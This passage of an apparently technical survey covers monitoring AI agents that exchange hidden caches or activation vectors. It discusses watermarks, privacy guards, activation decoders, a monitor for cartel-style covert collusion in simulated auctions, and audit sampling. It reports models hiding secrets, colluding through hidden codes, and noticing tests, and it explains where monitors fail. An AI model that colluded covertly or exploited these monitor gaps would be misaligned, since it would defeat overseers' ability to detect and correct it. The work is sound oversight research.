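Every altered cache scored above the threshold, so the rule would have accepted caches that made almost every answer wrong. Beheshti and Xu count these cases as successful detections because the watermark was still present. Raising the threshold would not help, because harmless 8-bit storage lowered the score more than the harmful direction did.

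Scores for individual layers were more useful. Altering the values in 17 layers lowered the scores in exactly those layers. But this result came from comparing the same caches before and after the change, and a receiver has only the later version. To detect the change, it would need to know each layer's normal score and how much that score varies.

Authentication codes and watermarks therefore suit different purposes. An authentication code rejects every change, including harmless compression. A watermark survives storage in 8 bits and can show which agent marked the cache, but it is weak evidence that the contents are unchanged. Compression that discards tokens causes false alarms, because the watermark's signs depend on each token's position. The watermark can also reveal when an agent has discarded its input. In a test where the second agent ignored the first one's cache and wrote its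 own, the first agent's mark was missing in 497 of 500 cases. The watermark check does not catch an agent that keeps its input and adds misleading content.

Speed may also be a problem. Marking a 14-token cache took about 224 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. Both times grow in proportion to length, so with the same code, marking 1,000 tokens would take about 16 seconds and checking them about 11. Beheshti and Xu expect that a version written for graphics processors would be much faster.

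### Limiting the private information in a cache

Tags and watermarks don't reveal what a cache contains. One response is to remove unwanted content from the cache before sending it. In *LCGuard* (2026), Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues trained a network to change each cache so that the receiver can still do its task but an adversary can't recover the sender's private input.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, a decoder learns to reconstruct the private input from the changed caches. In the other, LCGuard adjusts its changes to make the decoder's reconstructions worse while keeping the agents' answers good. A single number sets the weight of privacy relative to usefulness.

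The table gives results for four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence on PrivacyLens, a test of how agents handle private information. All scores run from 0 to 1, and attack success measures how often the adversary recovered private information.

| Protection | Task accuracy | Helpfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| Training agents to keep secrets | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.845 |
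| Random noise | 0.420 | 0.285 | 0.332 |
| LCGuard, each agent separately | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.259 |
| LCGuard, all agents together | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.216 |

LCGuard cut attack success by about three quarters and helpfulness by about a tenth. Adding noise did worse on both measures because it damaged both useful and private information. Training the agents to keep secrets hardly reduced attack success, presumably because it changed what they wrote more than what their caches held. Training LCGuard on all the agents' caches together worked better than training it on each agent's separately, since an adversary can combine clues from several caches.

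The adversary still succeeded about a fifth of the time, and a stronger decoder might recover more. For Llama-3.1-8B, each method's helpfulness and attack-success scores on one benchmark match its scores on another to three decimal places, which suggests a reporting error.

LCGuard, like the corrective guard for translated caches, changes a state but does not reveal its contents to an overseer. It may even make oversight harder, because a cache that is hard for an adversary to decode will probably be hard for an overseer to decode too. The overseer would then need the original cache or the text it was computed from.

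### Decoders that answer questions about activations

An overseer would ideally translate a state into plain language to learn what it contains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders that answer questions about another model's activations. Each decoder is a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter. Software inserts the activations at placeholder tokens in the decoder's prompt, and a question follows, such as whether the text they came from is positive. The roughly one million training examples included questions about system prompts and tasks that involved predicting the words near an activation.

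They then tested the decoders on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty models each had a secret word, which they hinted at but never stated. The decoders named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting internal states. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The decoders were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so this approach might help reveal what a fine-tuned sender adds to a shared state, though it usually missed the secret word.

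Even a correct answer from a decoder may give an overseer no new information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, which the overseer may already have. The paper also lists hallucination and vagueness among decoders' problems.

A decoder may fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned decoders that do this for particular concepts.

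### Decoders that write descriptions

Asking a question requires some idea of what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a pair of models. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction $\hat h$. The researchers measure the fit with

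$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their decoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can provide good leads. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote anything in it. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

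Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. According to figures cited in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four decoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model that read only the descriptions classified the original texts correctly 79 to 86% of the time, but the texts contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave the real name behind a person's stage name, and the description correctly said that a real name was coming but made up several wrong ones.

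Training for better reconstruction doesn't make the descriptions more truthful. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, the rate of false claims stayed about the same. In Lek and colleagues' runs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, though a different training method slowed the increase. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* includes a more extreme test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which one decoder started on deliberately false descriptions. After training, its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal decoder, but 99.3% of its claims were still false or implausible.

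These studies check claims against the source text. This is a problem for monitoring shared state because an overseer most needs to find influence that the text does not show, and a true report of such influence would count as unsupported. An unsupported claim could therefore be true or made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as leads to confirm with other methods. They also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across nearby tokens.

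These decoders read residual-stream vectors, not keys and values, so using them on caches would take extra work. The overseer would have to record the sender's residual vectors while the sender runs, or decode the receiver's activations after the receiver has used the cache. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer's activations for every token of a 1,000-token prompt would take about 500,000 tokens.

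Checking only some tokens saves time but can miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers decoded 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, they found this suspicion less often than by reading the responses.

### Measuring what the receiver will do

Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor that both inspects a hidden message and measures its effect. They tested it in simulated auctions between language models, some of which belonged to a cartel whose goal was to keep prices low. One bidder passed a single vector to another, and the software placed it in the receiver's input before the receiver bid. In the harmful condition, the vector was a fixed code that the researchers had optimised to encourage low bids. In three of four model families, it raised the share of low bids by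 56 to 63 percentage points compared with independent bidding.

The monitor learns from harmless messages only, so it needs no examples of collusion. It makes three checks in order:

1. **Unusual numbers:** it measures how far the message is from the average harmless message, in standard deviations.
2. **Effect on the bid:** it compares the receiver's bid probabilities with those from a matched case, preferably one in which the software blocked the message.
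3. **Unusual features:** it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a small number of recurring features, to look for features that are rare in harmless messages.

A message moves to the next check only if its score is higher than those of 95% of harmless messages. For the second check, the score is

$$S_2 = \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a] - \mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

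where $a$ is the bid, $p$ gives the bid probabilities with the message, and $q$ gives them for the matched case. The first term measures how much the message lowers the average bid. The second measures any change in the probabilities, including changes that leave the average the same.

Kaur and colleagues report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor averaged 0.993 when both bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different models and an adapter translated the vector.

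These figures measure more than the detection of hidden messages, because in some of the harmful cases the bidders colluded in public text and the hidden vector was harmless. The hidden code was also always the same, and the receiver was prompted to look for strategic intent in the vector, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a code that agents developed themselves.

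In a separate test with 25 to 100 bidders, only the hidden code counted as harmful. A monitor that used only the effect on the bid had an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight settings. The check for unusual numbers scored 0.500 to 0.667, and the combined monitor scored 0.917 to 1.000. Each setting had only 2 to 12 held-out groups, but the results suggest that running the receiver was much more informative than inspecting the vector.

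That check always needs a matched case. An operator who runs the receiver can create one by running it again without the message, which takes extra compute. The comparison shows whether the message had an effect, much as the mismatched-message tests of Zhang and Emu show whether a message's specific content had one. Neither test shows whether the effect is harmful, since a useful message also changes the receiver's answer. The researchers already knew that lower bids were harmful in these auctions, but for open-ended work someone would have to define harm for each task.

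### False alarms when harm is rare

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose agents exchange 100,000 messages and 10 of them are harmful. An AUROC of 0.993 means that, on average, 0.7% of the harmless messages, or about 700, score higher than a given harmful one. At an AUROC of 0.854, about 14,600 harmless messages do.

The number of alarms also depends on the threshold. If a fraction $\pi$ of messages are harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction $t$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

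$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

A single check with the 95% threshold flags about 5% of harmless messages, which in this example is about 5,000 false alarms. Even if the check catches all 10 harmful messages, only about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

Requiring a message to fail all three checks helps if the checks make unrelated mistakes. The false alarm rate would then be $0.05^3$, which gives about 12 false alarms in this example, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. But the first and third checks examine the same vector, so they probably flag many of the same harmless messages. If all three always made the same mistakes, there would still be about 5,000 false alarms.

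For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless message in 10,000. An operator would need to test it on about 30,000 independent harmless messages to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, even if the test produced no false alarms.

### Requiring a text record

An operator can avoid much of this problem by requiring agents to communicate in text. The drawbacks vary by task. In Brito and Baquero's tests, using only short statements lowered accuracy and increased the estimated time per question from 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on HiddenBench and from 0.36 to 1.10 seconds on HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B. But it avoided sending an average of 279 MB of cache per HiddenBench question. Kaur and colleagues report that LatentMAS used 50 to 80% fewer tokens than text-based systems.

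When the receiver can already answer alone, replacing the cache with text may slow the exchange without reducing accuracy much, since Cheng and colleagues found that the cache's specific content hardly mattered on standard benchmarks. Using text doesn't completely solve the monitoring problem, because agents can hide coded messages in ordinary sentences.

Another option is to let agents share caches and also require a text record. A summary is not enough, because in Brito and Baquero's work the coordinator acted on caches that the statements did not describe. The record must contain the sender's full input so an auditor can rebuild the cache and check it, as with a prefix cache. This can also confirm the cache entries from wordless reasoning steps, although it does not make them readable.

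Rebuilding every cache would cancel much of the time saved, but the auditor can check a random sample. If the auditor rebuilds a fraction $p$ of all caches and someone has altered $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 100 caches were altered, checking a random 1% of all caches would find at least one of them 63% of the time, and checking 5% would do so more than 99% of the time. If only one cache were altered, a 1% check would miss it 99% of the time. Random checks therefore work better against repeated tampering than against a single serious incident.

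A full text record can also conflict with privacy. Cheng and colleagues mention a medical system in which agents at different hospitals keep patient records local and exchange compact caches. Sending all the text to a central log would defeat the purpose of keeping the records local. The caches are not private by default either, since attacks on Asif and colleagues' unprotected system succeeded 87% of the time. Each hospital could instead keep its own text records and let an auditor rebuild selected caches on site.
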